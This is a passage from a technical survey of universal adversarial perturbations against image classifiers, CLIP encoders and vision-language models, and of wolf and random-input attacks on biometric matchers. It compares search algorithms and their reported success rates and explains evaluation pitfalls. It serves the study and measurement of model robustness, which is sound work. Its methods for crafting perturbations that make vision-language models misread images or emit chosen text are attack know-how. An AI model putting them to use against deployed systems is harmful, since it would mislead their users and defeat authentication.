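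Amada and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who enrols the altered photograph so that other people can later pass as him. The photograph is then the template, and the people presenting their faces are the population. The photograph is an artificial lamb, in the 1998 terminology. The system compares two faces by the distance between their embeddings, the vectors that a network computes from the photographs. This distance is the same in both directions, so the photograph would match just as many people if the attacker presented it at the camera instead.

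Papers on neural face matchers use the term WAP for attacks with whole face images generated by a network. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* and *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks on Face* (2020) both use Une's definition. The 2020 paper also describes earlier work as maximising the WAPs of fingerprint images, but strictly, the WAP is a property of the matching system, and an individual image has only an acceptance rate.

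Researchers have not agreed on how often a perturbation must succeed to count as universal. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* requires success on "most" images, and *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) requires it on a large subset of the dataset. The cutoff does not affect the maximum, just as the choice between definitions of a wolf does not.

The choice of population affects which perturbation is best. Tsuzuku (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, distinguishes perturbations that transfer between classifiers from perturbations that transfer between inputs. The 2017 paper tested both kinds of transfer by making a perturbation for each of six networks and trying it on all six. The perturbation made for VGG-F did best on that network, where it changed 93.7% of the labels, but it averaged only 57.6% over the six networks. The perturbation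 made for VGG-16 had the best average, 65.1%, although it changed just 63.4% of the labels on VGG-F.

### One whole input and one classifier

Suppose the attacker may submit any photograph to one fixed classifier. The classifier gives each photograph a single label, which is either right or wrong, so each photograph's attack success rate is either 0% or 100%. The maximum is therefore 100% if the classifier gets even one photograph wrong. It would be 100% both for a classifier that errs once in a million images and for one that guesses at random.

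Defining success as passing for a randomly chosen person doesn't help. If a classifier gives every photograph one of n people's names, and the attacker's target is drawn at random from those n people, then every photograph succeeds with probability 1/n, because its label can match only one name. This is true however good or bad the classifier is.

A matching system avoids the problem because one input can match many templates. Each template turns the matcher into a separate classifier with two labels, "accept" and "reject", and WAP averages over these classifiers. WAP is therefore closest in structure to the attack that uses one input on many models. A universal perturbation can also be tested on many cases, but these come from adding it to different images while the classifier stays the same.

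A classifier that adds random noise to an image before labelling it is a partial exception, because the same photograph can succeed on some runs and fail on others. The photograph then has a success rate between 0% and 100%, but that rate reflects the noise and gives no information about other images or models.

### Clean error, universal error and per-input error

Write wrong(v, x) = 1 if the classifier gives x + v a wrong label, and 0 otherwise. Three error rates follow, depending on how much freedom the attacker has:

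- Clean error = average over x of wrong(0, x).
- Worst-case universal error = max over v of ( average over x of wrong(v, x) ).
- Per-input adversarial error = average over x of ( max over v of wrong(v, x) ).

The maximum runs over all changes v up to the size limit. A universal attacker picks one v for all images, while a per-input attacker looks at each image and picks a v for it.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove that

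clean error ≤ worst-case universal error ≤ per-input adversarial error.

The first inequality holds because the attacker can choose v = 0, which leaves the images unchanged and produces the clean error. The best v produces at least that much error. The second holds because an attacker who can change each image separately can still apply the best shared change to all of them, so the error is at least the worst-case universal error.

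An invented example with five photographs and three candidate perturbations shows how the rates come apart. A cross marks a wrong label.

| Photo | True label | No change | + a | + b | + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | dog ✗ | cat | dog ✗ | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat | dog ✗ | dog ✗ | cat |
| 3 | dog | dog | cat ✗ | cat ✗ | dog |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | dog | bird ✗ |
| 5 | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird |
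| Wrong labels | | 20% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Changed labels | | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The clean error is 20%. The best shared perturbation is b, so the worst-case universal error is 60%. An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each photo can also make the classifier get photo 4 wrong by using c there. No perturbation works on photo 5, so the per-input adversarial error is 80%.

The first inequality resembles FAR ≤ WAP but holds for a different reason. The FAR is an average over many inputs that the attacker could have chosen. The clean error is the score of a single choice, the perturbation of size zero, so the inequality is guaranteed only if the attacker can choose it. For example, if the attacker had to use perturbation a and photo 1 were the only photograph, the clean error would be 100% and the universal error 0%.

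The second inequality compares the maximum with the rate obtained by reversing the order of maximum and average. The reversed rate is useless in biometrics because it is close to 100% for any working system. For a classifier, it is informative if the size limit is small enough, because many images may then resist every allowed change. Most research on adversarial examples measures this reversed rate.

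The two ends of the inequality can be far apart. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that ResNet50, a standard network, correctly labelled 70.8% of validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Small changes made separately for each image could fool it on 94.2% of them. These figures don't show where between the two ends the worst-case universal error lies.

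For a very simple classifier, one can work out the gap exactly. Let a classifier with two labels multiply each pixel value by a fixed weight, add up the results and answer "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Adding the same v to every image adds the same number to every total. A shared perturbation can therefore push cats towards "dog" or dogs towards "cat", but never both. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on clean images, and that a share α of all images are cats close enough to the boundary for an allowed change to push them over, while a share β are dogs of which the same is true. Then

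per-input adversarial error = α + β, and worst-case universal error = the larger of α and β.

The universal error is at least half the per-input error. If half the images are cats, half are dogs, and each image has an allowed perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel it, the universal error is 50% and the per-input error is 100%.

The calculation also suggests why universal perturbations exist, since a change that pushes one cat image over the boundary tends to push others the same way. Sutton and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers under mild conditions on the data, a perturbation that succeeds on one image also succeeds with high probability on other images of the same class. They extend their main results to classifiers with curved boundaries.

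Mummadi and colleagues offer another reason for the gap, based on networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian and so on. A change made for one image can weaken features already in it, such as the edge of a windowsill. With a shared change, the attacker doesn't know where the windowsills will be, so they can only add new patterns, which have to be stronger.

Because of this difference, two networks can rank one way by per-input error and the other way by universal error. Mummadi's team trained one network on images with changes specific to each image and another on images with changes shared across images. They then looked for the smallest change that would make each network output a prescribed false scene. When the change was specific to each image, it had to reach 11 on the 0–255 scale to fool the first network and 5.9 to fool the second. When the change was shared,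 it had to reach 62.5 for the first and 111.7 for the second. These are the smallest successful changes the team found, and smaller ones may exist.

Other rates lie between the per-input error and the universal error. Mummadi and colleagues split the images into groups and let the attacker choose one change per group. With one image per group, the rate is the per-input error. Merging groups in pairs gives the attacker fewer choices, so the rate falls or stays the same, but it never drops below the universal error. Xu and Singh instead let the attacker choose separately for each image, but only among changes that fool at least k images in total. In the table, the rate is 80% for k = 1. For k = 2, only changes a and b remain, and the rate falls to 60%, which equals the worst-case universal error.

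### Wrong labels and changed labels

Many papers, including *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, report a fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not the original prediction was right. This measure doesn't require true labels, so it also works on photographs that nobody has classified by hand.

In the table, perturbation a has the highest fooling rate and b causes the most errors. Perturbation c changes two of the five labels but leaves the error rate at 20%, because it corrects one mistake while causing another.

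The two measures differ by at most the clean error. If the classifier initially labels an image correctly, the label becomes wrong exactly when it changes, so only images that were initially misclassified can count towards one measure and not the other. This bound holds for every perturbation, so it also holds for the two maxima.

The difference between fooling rate and error rate hardly matters for an accurate classifier. It matters more for ResNet50, which had a clean error of 29.2% in the experiments by Sutton and colleagues, so a fooling rate of 80% would be compatible with any error rate from 50.8% to 100%. The true error rate would probably be in the upper part of this range, because with 1,000 classes, a wrong label that changes will seldom change to the right one. If it never did, and correct and incorrect labels changed equally often, the error rate would be 29.2% + 0.8 × 70.8%,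 or about 86%.

The maximum fooling rate can also be lower than the clean error, because a zero perturbation changes no labels and so scores 0% rather than the clean error. For example, if a classifier labels every input "cat", no perturbation can change its output, so its maximum fooling rate is 0%, even though with 1,000 equally common classes it is wrong 99.9% of the time. In one paper, Xu and Singh count changed labels in their definition of worst-case robustness but wrong labels in their training method.

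### Why a perturbation needs a size limit

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and software usually sets anything below that range to 0 and anything above it to 255. An attacker who is allowed to add or subtract 255 can therefore turn any pixel value into 255 or 0, whatever it was before. This lets him replace every photograph with the same picture of his choice, made only of 0s and 255s, and the classifier will give them all the same label.

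If the classifier gives every photograph the same label, that label is right only for photographs that belong to the class. An attacker who can find a picture for any class will pick the rarest one, making the classifier's error rate one minus that class's share of the photographs. With 1,000 equally common classes, this is 99.9%. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class, so the classifier would get 50 right and 49,950 wrong. If the software doesn't cut off extreme values, the attacker can approach the same error rate by making the perturbation so large that the photograph hardly affects the result.

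The figure depends almost entirely on the test set. It is 90% for ten equally common classes and 50% for two. If 99% of the X-rays in a test set show healthy patients, an overwritten image that the classifier labels "ill" produces 99% errors. A good classifier and a bad one get the same score, as long as both assign the rarest label to some image. The figure is also not a strict ceiling, because a perturbation that left the photographs visible could in principle make the classifier label every cat a dog and every dog a cat, producing 100% errors.

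The size limit also ensures that the original label still applies. If an attacker covers a photograph of a cat with a picture of a dog, "dog" is a sensible answer. WAP needs no such limit, because a pattern of ambiguous vein pixels is not the enrolled person's finger, so accepting it is always a mistake.

The limits in use are small. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* uses one of two limits, each about 4% of the corresponding value for an average image. One allows each pixel value to change by at most 10, when the largest value in an average image is about 250. The other limits the perturbation's length as a vector to 2,000, when the length of an average image is about 50,000.

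Mummadi and colleagues instead fix the error rate at 75% and look for the smallest size limit at which a shared perturbation reaches it. For a network with 93.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they found such a perturbation of size 14.9. For a network with 77.57% accuracy on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a perturbation of size 8.4 was enough. A weaker attack would have given larger figures and made the networks look more robust, so both figures are upper limits on the size an attacker needs. The chosen error rate also has to suit the number of classes. In the cat-and-dog example with equal classes, no shared perturbation raises the error rate above 50%, so no limit would be large enough to reach 75%.

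A small perturbation may still outweigh the image in the network's internal features. According to *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (Zhang, 2020), universal perturbations contain the dominant features, and the images behave like noise added to them. Consistent with this account, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that its perturbations moved most images into a few dominant labels that had not been chosen in advance. The paper hypothesizes that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

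### What the number means in each setting

The meaning of the maximum depends on what varies in the population. For a fingerprint reader, the WAP is the chance of getting past a randomly chosen person's template. For a camera, the worst-case universal error is the share of pictures misclassified while the perturbation is present. Mummadi and colleagues mention work by Li, Schmidt and Kolter in which a semi-transparent sticker on a camera adds the same pattern to every image, so the attacker has to attach it only once.

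The average can also hide a small group that suffers most of the damage. The universal error is insensitive to rare classes, just as WAP is insensitive to lambs. If stop signs make up 2% of traffic sign images, a perturbation that makes the network misread every stop sign adds only two percentage points to the error. This could easily happen, since perturbations tend to transfer within a class. The remedy is to compute the maximum with stop signs alone as the population.

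Whether the attacker chooses a whole input or a small addition affects both what the maximum means and how to compute it. A universal error can't be interpreted without its size limit. Enlarging the set A can't lower the maximum, so an attack limited to small changes of one face photograph gives a lower bound on the WAP of the same matcher, apart from sampling error.

The maximum also means something different for a classifier because the attacker has a different goal. In a matching system the attacker wants one outcome, acceptance, whereas a classifier with 1,000 labels has 999 wrong answers for each image, and any of them counts as a success. Counting only one chosen label brings the two goals closer, for instance when the attacker wants every sign to read as "speed limit 80". This rate is never higher than the rate for any wrong label, as long as it excludes images that really belong to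 the chosen class. If the attacker may overwrite the image, the maximum rate for a chosen label rises to 100% for every label that the classifier ever uses.

The baseline error affects comparisons between systems, but not the definition of the maximum or how it is computed. The artificial object in the vein-reader test could succeed 32 times as often as an ordinary finger only because the baseline was so low. ResNet50's clean error is 29.2%, so no perturbation can multiply it by more than about 3.4 without exceeding 100%. A ratio of 3 would be nearly the worst possible result for this classifier but modest for a fingerprint reader. Very low rates also take more data to measure. Distinguishing a WAP of one in a million from zero requires millions of templates or a formula.

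### How the network makes the maximum harder to find

Une and colleagues could calculate a WAP because their fingerprint matcher followed a written rule. A trained network has millions of adjustable numbers and no short formula that shows which input is best. Mummadi and colleagues call an exact evaluation intractable for their networks, and Xu and Singh call the exact maximisation computationally impractical. The definition stays the same, but researchers usually report the success rate of the best perturbation a search has found, which is a lower bound on the maximum. Biometric systems can use written or learned rules, and neural face matchers, which use learned ones, present the same difficulty.

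Testing random perturbations is a poor substitute for searching for a small one that causes an error. Sutton and colleagues took the ImageNet images for which they had found a small change that made ResNet50 give a wrong label, and applied 2,000 random changes to each, up to ten times as large. ResNet50 mislabeled only 2.5% of these images even once, so an engineer who tested it with random noise would conclude that it was stable.

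Random whole inputs can be much more effective than random small changes. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, submitted uniformly random inputs to biometric systems based on machine learning. One of these systems had an average false positive rate of 3%, but random inputs succeeded up to 78% of the time. The difference is plausible because a random whole input usually lands far from any real sample, where training has done little to determine the output. A random small change leaves the image near its starting point and, in a space with many dimensions, rarely points towards the boundary.

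Neural classifiers also make the number of errors hard to maximise directly. A perturbation either succeeds or fails on each input, so a small improvement to it often leaves the number of wrong labels unchanged and gives no direction for the search. Researchers therefore maximise the loss, a smooth quantity that grows as the network's confidence in the correct label falls. The perturbation with the highest average loss may not cause the most errors.

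Suppose one perturbation fools the network on one image out of ten, with a loss of 50, and another fools it on eight, with a loss of 2 each. The remaining losses are close to zero. The average losses are 5 and 1.6, so the search picks the perturbation with 10% errors over the one with 80%. Mummadi and colleagues call this tendency "winner-takes-all" and prevent it by capping each image's loss at about 1.6, the value at which confidence in the correct label has fallen to 20%. The averages become 0.16 and 1.3, and the search picks the second perturbation.

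An attacker with a universal perturbation doesn't know which images it will be applied to, just as a wolf attacker doesn't know the victim's template. Both have to search on a stand-in sample and hope that the result carries over. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* computes its perturbations on 10,000 images and tests them on 50,000 others. The maximum means the same thing in both settings, but computing it now introduces sampling error. If the attacker sees each image and has time to compute a change for it, the per-input error is the relevant rate instead of the universal error.

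Limits on retries do not change what the maximum means or how it is computed, because it describes a single attempt. The bound for several attempts also carries over. If an attacker tries k perturbations one after another on the same image, the probability of at least one wrong label is at most k times the worst-case universal error. This bound is useful for a WAP of 0.02%, but for a universal error of 60% it exceeds 100% at the second attempt.

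The per-input error is a better limit for classifiers, because if no allowed change makes the classifier mislabel an image, no list of those changes will either. In the table, an attacker who tries b and then c gets a wrong label at least once on four of the five photographs. This equals the per-input error of 80%, so further attempts would not help.

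## How are strong universal perturbations found, and how often do they succeed?

Every attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case universal error, because a perturbation that nobody has tried may do more damage. A weak search therefore makes a classifier look safer than it is. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) attacked one CIFAR-10 network in several ways, limiting each perturbation to a size of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network mislabelled 4.8% of clean test images. A perturbation from basic gradient ascent raised the error rate to 57.4%, one from an older algorithm raised it to 80.0%, and those from three refined versions of gradient ascent raised it to between 86% and 87%. The strongest attack in the paper reached 90.8%.

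### The 2017 algorithm

The older algorithm comes from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. It starts with a perturbation v of zero and builds it up one image at a time:

1. Take the next image x and add the current v. If the label has already changed, move on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the shortest further change that gives x + v a new label.
3. Add this change to v. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest vector that doesn't.
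4. After the last image, compute the fooling rate on the whole set. Stop if it has reached a chosen target, and otherwise go through the images again.

Step 3 cuts every larger change back to 10 if the limit is 10 per pixel value, or shrinks the whole vector if the limit applies to the vector's length. Step 2 has no exact solution for a deep network, so the algorithm approximates one with DeepFool, which treats the nearby class boundaries as flat.

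Each step of the algorithm adjusts the perturbation to fool the network on a single image, rather than to maximise the number of errors or any other total over the images. A step may undo an earlier success, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that the algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge. The search also stops once it reaches the target success rate, even if a higher rate is possible. Shuffling the images produces a different perturbation, and five made this way for the network GoogLeNet were nearly perpendicular to each other. A network therefore has many effective perturbations, and each run finds only one.

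The 2017 paper computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet images and measured these fooling rates on 50,000 others:

| Network | Each pixel value changes by at most 10 | Vector length at most 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

VGG-16 is the most vulnerable of the six networks under the length limit, but the second least vulnerable under the per-value limit. Each limit allows some perturbations that the other forbids, so the maximum under one doesn't bound the maximum under the other. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each of them by 10, which the per-value limit allows, produces a vector of length 3,880, nearly twice what the length limit allows. Changing a single value by 100 breaks the per-value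 limit but produces a vector of length 100, well within the length limit.

The fooling rates on new images were within 2.4 percentage points of those on the images used for the search. The number of images used for the search made a larger difference. On GoogLeNet, the same algorithm reached a fooling rate of a little over 30% with 500 images and 78.9% with 10,000. Even the lower rate is impressive, since 500 images cover at most half of the 1,000 classes.

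### Gradient ascent on an average loss

Instead of repairing one failure at a time, Shafahi and colleagues improve the perturbation for many images at once. They maximise

L(v) = average over images x of min( loss(x + v), β ),

where v must stay within the size limit and the loss is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct label. The search takes a batch of images, such as 128, and computes how the average loss would change with each entry of v. It then moves v a small step in the direction that increases the loss, brings it back within the limit if necessary, and continues with the next batch.

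The cap β stops a single image from dominating the average, as does the cap of about 1.6 that Mummadi and colleagues used. In an attack on Inception-V3, Shafahi's team used a looser cap of 9, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.01% in the correct label. The attack still did better than it did without a cap.

Even a capped loss is only a substitute for the number of errors. If the network's confidence in the correct label falls from 90% to 51%, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.67, but the network still predicts that label.

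Shafahi's team compared the two searches on ImageNet, giving each the same 5,000 images, the same perturbation limit of 10 and ten passes through the data. On Inception-V1, the perturbation from the 2017 algorithm caused an error rate of 59.3% on new images, and the one from gradient ascent caused 80.2%. On VGG-16, the rates were 64.0% and 77.5%. Gradient ascent was also faster, taking 8 minutes instead of 164 on Inception-V1 and 16 minutes instead of 101 on VGG-16. The 2017 algorithm might have narrowed the gap with more passes, but an evaluator who stopped after ten would have measured Inception-V1's accuracy as 40.7%, about twice the 19.8% it had under gradient ascent.

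### Singular vectors

A perturbation can also do harm by disturbing the features that a network computes on the way to its answer. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the small change that moves the output of one hidden layer the most. For a small v, the output moves by approximately J(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each output of the layer responds to each pixel value. They therefore maximise

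Σ over images x of ‖J(x)v‖_q^q, with the largest entry of v fixed at 10.

The attack uses q = 10, which gives the most weight to the layer outputs that move furthest. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the matrix made by stacking the Jacobians of all the images. For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, storing this matrix would take about 30 terabytes. The power method avoids storing the matrix by starting from any v and repeatedly computing the matrix's effect on it.

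With 64 images, this method reached a fooling rate of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50, measured on 50,000 images. Sixteen images were enough for 56% on VGG-19, and using more than 64 made little difference. The 2017 algorithm needs far more data. It fooled VGG-19 only 14% of the time with 64 images at the same limit, but reaches 77.8% with 10,000.

Changing a hidden layer's output more doesn't necessarily cause more errors. In VGG-19, the best perturbation for one layer had a singular value of 785 and a fooling rate of 60%, while the best for a later layer had a singular value of 3,064 and a fooling rate of 52%. The objective also has the same value for v and −v, which change the layer's output equally in opposite directions but may change different numbers of labels. In some cases, a perturbation made for another network fooled a network more often than the one made for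 it, so the one made for it was not the best available.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, describe a simpler version that doesn't need the hidden layers. For each of 64 images, they compute the direction in which an ordinary per-image attack would change it, such as the gradient of the loss. They scale these directions to length one, stack them as the rows of a matrix and take its top singular vector. This vector is the direction best aligned with the 64 attack directions, as measured by average squared cosine.

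The compromise is weak when the perturbation is small. When the perturbation's length was 4% of an average image's length, the gradient version had a fooling rate of 12% on VGG-16, 13% on VGG-19 and 10% on ResNet50. When its length was 14%, the rates were 34%, 38% and 28%. The 2017 algorithm did about as well with the same 64 images. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden-layer attack is stronger, but note that choosing its layer and norms took extensive experiments.

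They also prove a result that connects universal and per-image attacks. Let λ be the average squared cosine between v and the attack directions over the whole population. Suppose the per-image attack fools a share a of images with changes no longer than ε. For any δ between 0 and √λ, the theorem states that a change of length ε/δ along v fools at least a share of

a − (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²).

With a = 95%, λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, this share is about 82%, for a perturbation twice as long. The proof assumes that any change that reaches far enough along an image's own attack direction will fool the network. It also allows some images to receive +v and others −v. A universal perturbation has only one sign, so the better of the two is guaranteed to fool at least half the stated share, or 41%, the same factor of one half as for the linear classifier of cats and dogs.

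### Generator networks and searches without images

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, train a second network to produce the perturbations. This generator receives 100 random numbers and outputs a perturbation, which the attack scales to the permitted size and adds to a batch of images. The target network's response then shows how to adjust the generator. For each image, the training minimises

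max( log confidence in the original label − log confidence in the strongest other label, 0 ),

plus a penalty on the perturbation's size. The expression is positive as long as the original label leads and zero once another label overtakes it. An image that the perturbation already fools therefore adds nothing, which solves the problem of one runaway image without a separate cap. The drawback is that images that resist strongly contribute the most, even if no allowed perturbation could ever fool them.

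Hayes and Danezis trained the generator on 40,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 10,000 others. With changes limited to 10 per pixel value, the generator's perturbations caused error rates of 84.6% on VGG-19, 88.1% on ResNet-152 and 77.1% on Inception-V3, compared with 82.3%, 87.9% and 73.8% for the 2017 algorithm. Their results support their claim of consistent improvement over the earlier attack only for the per-value limit. Under the length limit, the 2017 algorithm did better on new images in four of six comparisons across ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

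Some searches need no photographs. They feed random noise to the network and look for a perturbation that makes its layers respond as strongly as possible. The excess activity is meant to drown out the features of real images. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, improve on this by using the unfinished perturbation as a source of images. They noticed that different parts of a perturbation look like different objects to the network, so they add noise to it, cut out random regions, enlarge them, and rotate, rescale or shuffle them. The search then uses the results in place of photographs and gives more weight to those on which the attack has so far failed.

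The method reached fooling rates of 96.3% on VGG-16, 94.7% on VGG-19, 91.8% on AlexNet, 85.7% on ResNet-152 and 81.4% on GoogLeNet. The earliest data-free attack in the same comparison reached 47.1% on VGG-16, so the known lower bound for data-free attacks on that network has more than doubled without any change to the network. The new method has the best average, but older data-free attacks did better on AlexNet (96.7%) and GoogLeNet (87.6%). Evaluators can get the tightest lower bound by running several attacks on each network and keeping the highest rate.

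All of these methods except the 2017 algorithm replace the number of errors with a smooth quantity so that they can follow its gradient. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* develops an evolutionary search, which tests candidates, keeps the best and varies them. This search doesn't need gradients, so it could in principle score candidates directly by the number of errors, but it has to test a great many of them.

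### Perturbations that survive rotation and other changes

A sticker on a camera lens may sit at a slight angle, and a pattern that works only in exactly the right position is of little use to an attacker. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore average over transformations as well as images. If τ is a random transformation, such as a rotation of up to 20 degrees, they look for the u that maximises

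average over x and τ of changed(x + τ(u)),

where changed is 1 if the image's label changes and 0 otherwise. The transformation applies to the perturbation while the photograph stays as it is. In the notation of maximum single-input success, the population now consists of pairs of an image and a transformation.

The search samples transformations at random and takes gradient steps on the average loss over images and samples. It repeats this on each batch until the estimated success rate under transformation reaches a set level. The reported score is the share of 738 sampled transformations under which the perturbation fools more than 60% of the test images. For rotations up to 20 degrees on Inception-v3, the robust perturbation scored 93.2%, ordinary gradient ascent over the same transformations scored 69.9%, and the 2017 algorithm scored 0%. For shifts up to two pixels, which are easier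 to withstand, the scores were 97.1%, 96.1% and 35.9%.

These scores measure how often a perturbation reaches a 60% fooling rate, not its average fooling rate. A perturbation that fooled 59% of images at every angle would score 0%, while a score of 93.2% guarantees an average of only about 56% (0.932 × 60%). We can't conclude from the two scores alone that the robust perturbation has the higher average. Xu and Singh do observe, however, that the 2017 perturbation loses its effect completely under the harder transformations. The robust search takes about four times as long as ordinary gradient ascent. With equal time, its score for rotations falls to 72.9%, only three points ahead of gradient ascent, but gradient ascent levels off and doesn't catch up when it runs longer.

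The choice of transformations matters as much as the choice of images. A perturbation trained to work under fog scored 95.2% under fog but 0.1% under a mixture of rotation, shifting, shearing, scaling and brightness changes. When Xu and Singh trained on a broad mixture of basic distortions instead, the score was at least 58% for every type of change they tested.

They used radio for their physical test because they had no equipment to print transparent stickers. The target was FIRE, a neural network that helps a mobile base station predict the quality of its channel to a phone. Their robust signal reduced the signal-to-noise ratio of the prediction by a median of 4.06 decibels. An ordinary universal perturbation reduced it by 1.91 decibels, hardly more than the 1.84 decibels from random noise.

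### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how the patches relate. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that recent studies have found limits to how well perturbations designed for convolutional networks work on transformers.

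Transformers can still be vulnerable to universal perturbations. Xu and Singh tested robust perturbations made for convolutional networks on a vision transformer, and these scored between 32% and 38%. A perturbation made for the transformer scored 88.5%, so an evaluation that only reused old perturbations would have missed most of the weakness.

The broadest recent results concern CLIP, a type of model that converts images and texts into embeddings and places an image close to a text that describes it. It can classify a photograph by finding the label whose embedding is nearest. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, use a CLIP image encoder, so one perturbation could affect many products.

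In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) searched for a universal perturbation that changed pixel values by at most 12 on the 0–255 scale. Using ImageNet photographs and a pool of 64 publicly available encoders, they minimised the similarity between each image's embeddings before and after the change. Each step used only 16 of the encoders, favouring those that the current perturbation fooled least. They then tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pool.

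The average success rate was 75.6% over eight classification datasets, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier attack. It ranged from 57.1% on STL10 to 97.8% on CIFAR-100, with 63.4% on ImageNet. The average rose with the size of the encoder pool, from 69.2% with 16 encoders to 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64, and these results give no reason to think the gains stop at 64. The attacker had no access to the nine target encoders, so a search aimed directly at one of them could probably succeed more often.

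The same perturbation also worked against four vision-language models, but its success rate varied widely. When the models described photographs from MSCOCO, the rate was 64.1% for BLIP2, 53.3% for OpenFlamingo-3B, 29.6% for LLaVA-7B and 28.6% for MiniGPT-4. On VizWiz, a set of questions about images, it was 67.3% for BLIP2 and 4.0% for MiniGPT-4. All four models date from 2023, so these rates may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

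Here "success" means the relative loss of performance, (clean score − attacked score) / clean score. For an encoder with a clean accuracy of 70%, a success rate of 63.4% leaves an accuracy of 25.6%, or an error rate of 74.4%. For captions, the score measures how closely the model's description resembles human ones, so a rate of 64.1% means that the score fell by 64.1%, not that 64.1% of the descriptions were wrong. The rate can be negative, as it was for one earlier attack that slightly improved the captions.

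### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Results for one network show how much the test conditions matter. Each of these perturbations changes the pixel values of ImageNet photographs by at most 10, and the target is always VGG-19:

| Search | Images used | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | 64 | fooling rate | 14% |
| Hidden-layer singular vector | 64 | fooling rate | 60% |
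| 2017 algorithm | 10,000 | fooling rate | 77.8% |
| 2017 algorithm, run by Hayes and Danezis | 40,000 | error rate | 82.3% |
| Generator network | 40,000 | error rate | 84.6% |

The 2017 algorithm appears three times in the table, with rates from 14% to 82.3%. The difference between its last two entries could come from the additional images, a different copy of VGG-19 or the measure. The measure could matter because VGG-19 mislabelled 29% of the photographs in this experiment even without a perturbation. Methods can be compared only at 64 images and at 40,000, where the entries share the same data and measure.

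Vision-language models make the problem worse because their output is free text. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, argue that published success rates of 60% to 80% do not distinguish between changing the model's answer in some way and making it produce the content the attacker chose. The second is much harder, so they score the two separately. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the second by requiring a patch on the image to make the model output "I am sorry", a phrase chosen because models rarely produce it by chance. A 50% success rate on this test could be harder to achieve than 90% on a test that counts any changed word.

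Papers also differ in what they allow the attacker to do. In *LAMP* (2026), which attacks models that take several images at once, the success rate rises sharply when the attacker may use two universal perturbations instead of one. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) lets the attacker both alter the image and substitute a fixed word into the text, with a separate limit for each. More options can raise the maximum success rate against the same model, so a higher rate may reflect the rules of the test rather than a better search or a weaker model.

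## What have single inputs achieved against neural matching systems?

An attacker at a face or fingerprint reader can submit any input, even one that isn't close to an original image. The success rate of his best input is the wolf attack probability (WAP), as it was for matchers with hand-written rules. When the matching rule is learned, researchers have to search for that input, and the crudest search is to submit random numbers.

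### Random numbers as a face

Zhao and colleagues rebuilt 16 authentication systems by combining four traits with four kinds of classifier. Each user has a separate classifier, trained to tell that user's samples from other people's, which replaces the template. For faces and voices, the classifier takes as input an embedding of 512 or 1,024 numbers from a neural network. For gait and touchscreen swipes, it uses features computed by hand-written rules.

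The team scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and tested each user's classifier with a million vectors of uniformly random numbers. Each cell in this table gives the average false acceptance rate (FAR) for other people's samples, at or near the equal error rate (EER), followed by the acceptance rate for random vectors.

| Trait | Linear support vector machine | Radial support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network |
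|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 16% / 24% | 14% / 18% | 9% / 3% | 21.5% / 20% |
| Touch | 32.5% / 49% | 26.5% / 41% | 21% / 23% | 32.5% / 30% |
| Face | 5% / 15% | 4% / 1% | 3% / 78% | 9.5% / 10% |
| Voice | 3% / 8% | 2% / 0% | 4% / 1% | 11.5% / 8% |

Random vectors were accepted more often than other people's samples in nine of the 16 systems. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a single-feature classifier. If all the user's samples lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it, a boundary at 0.5 makes no mistakes on human samples, yet it accepts half of random numbers between 0 and 1. Most of the feature space is empty, and training does little to determine the output there. In the face data, a user's own samples typically spanned about 10⁻⁹⁷ of the space, but the random forest accepted 78% of it.

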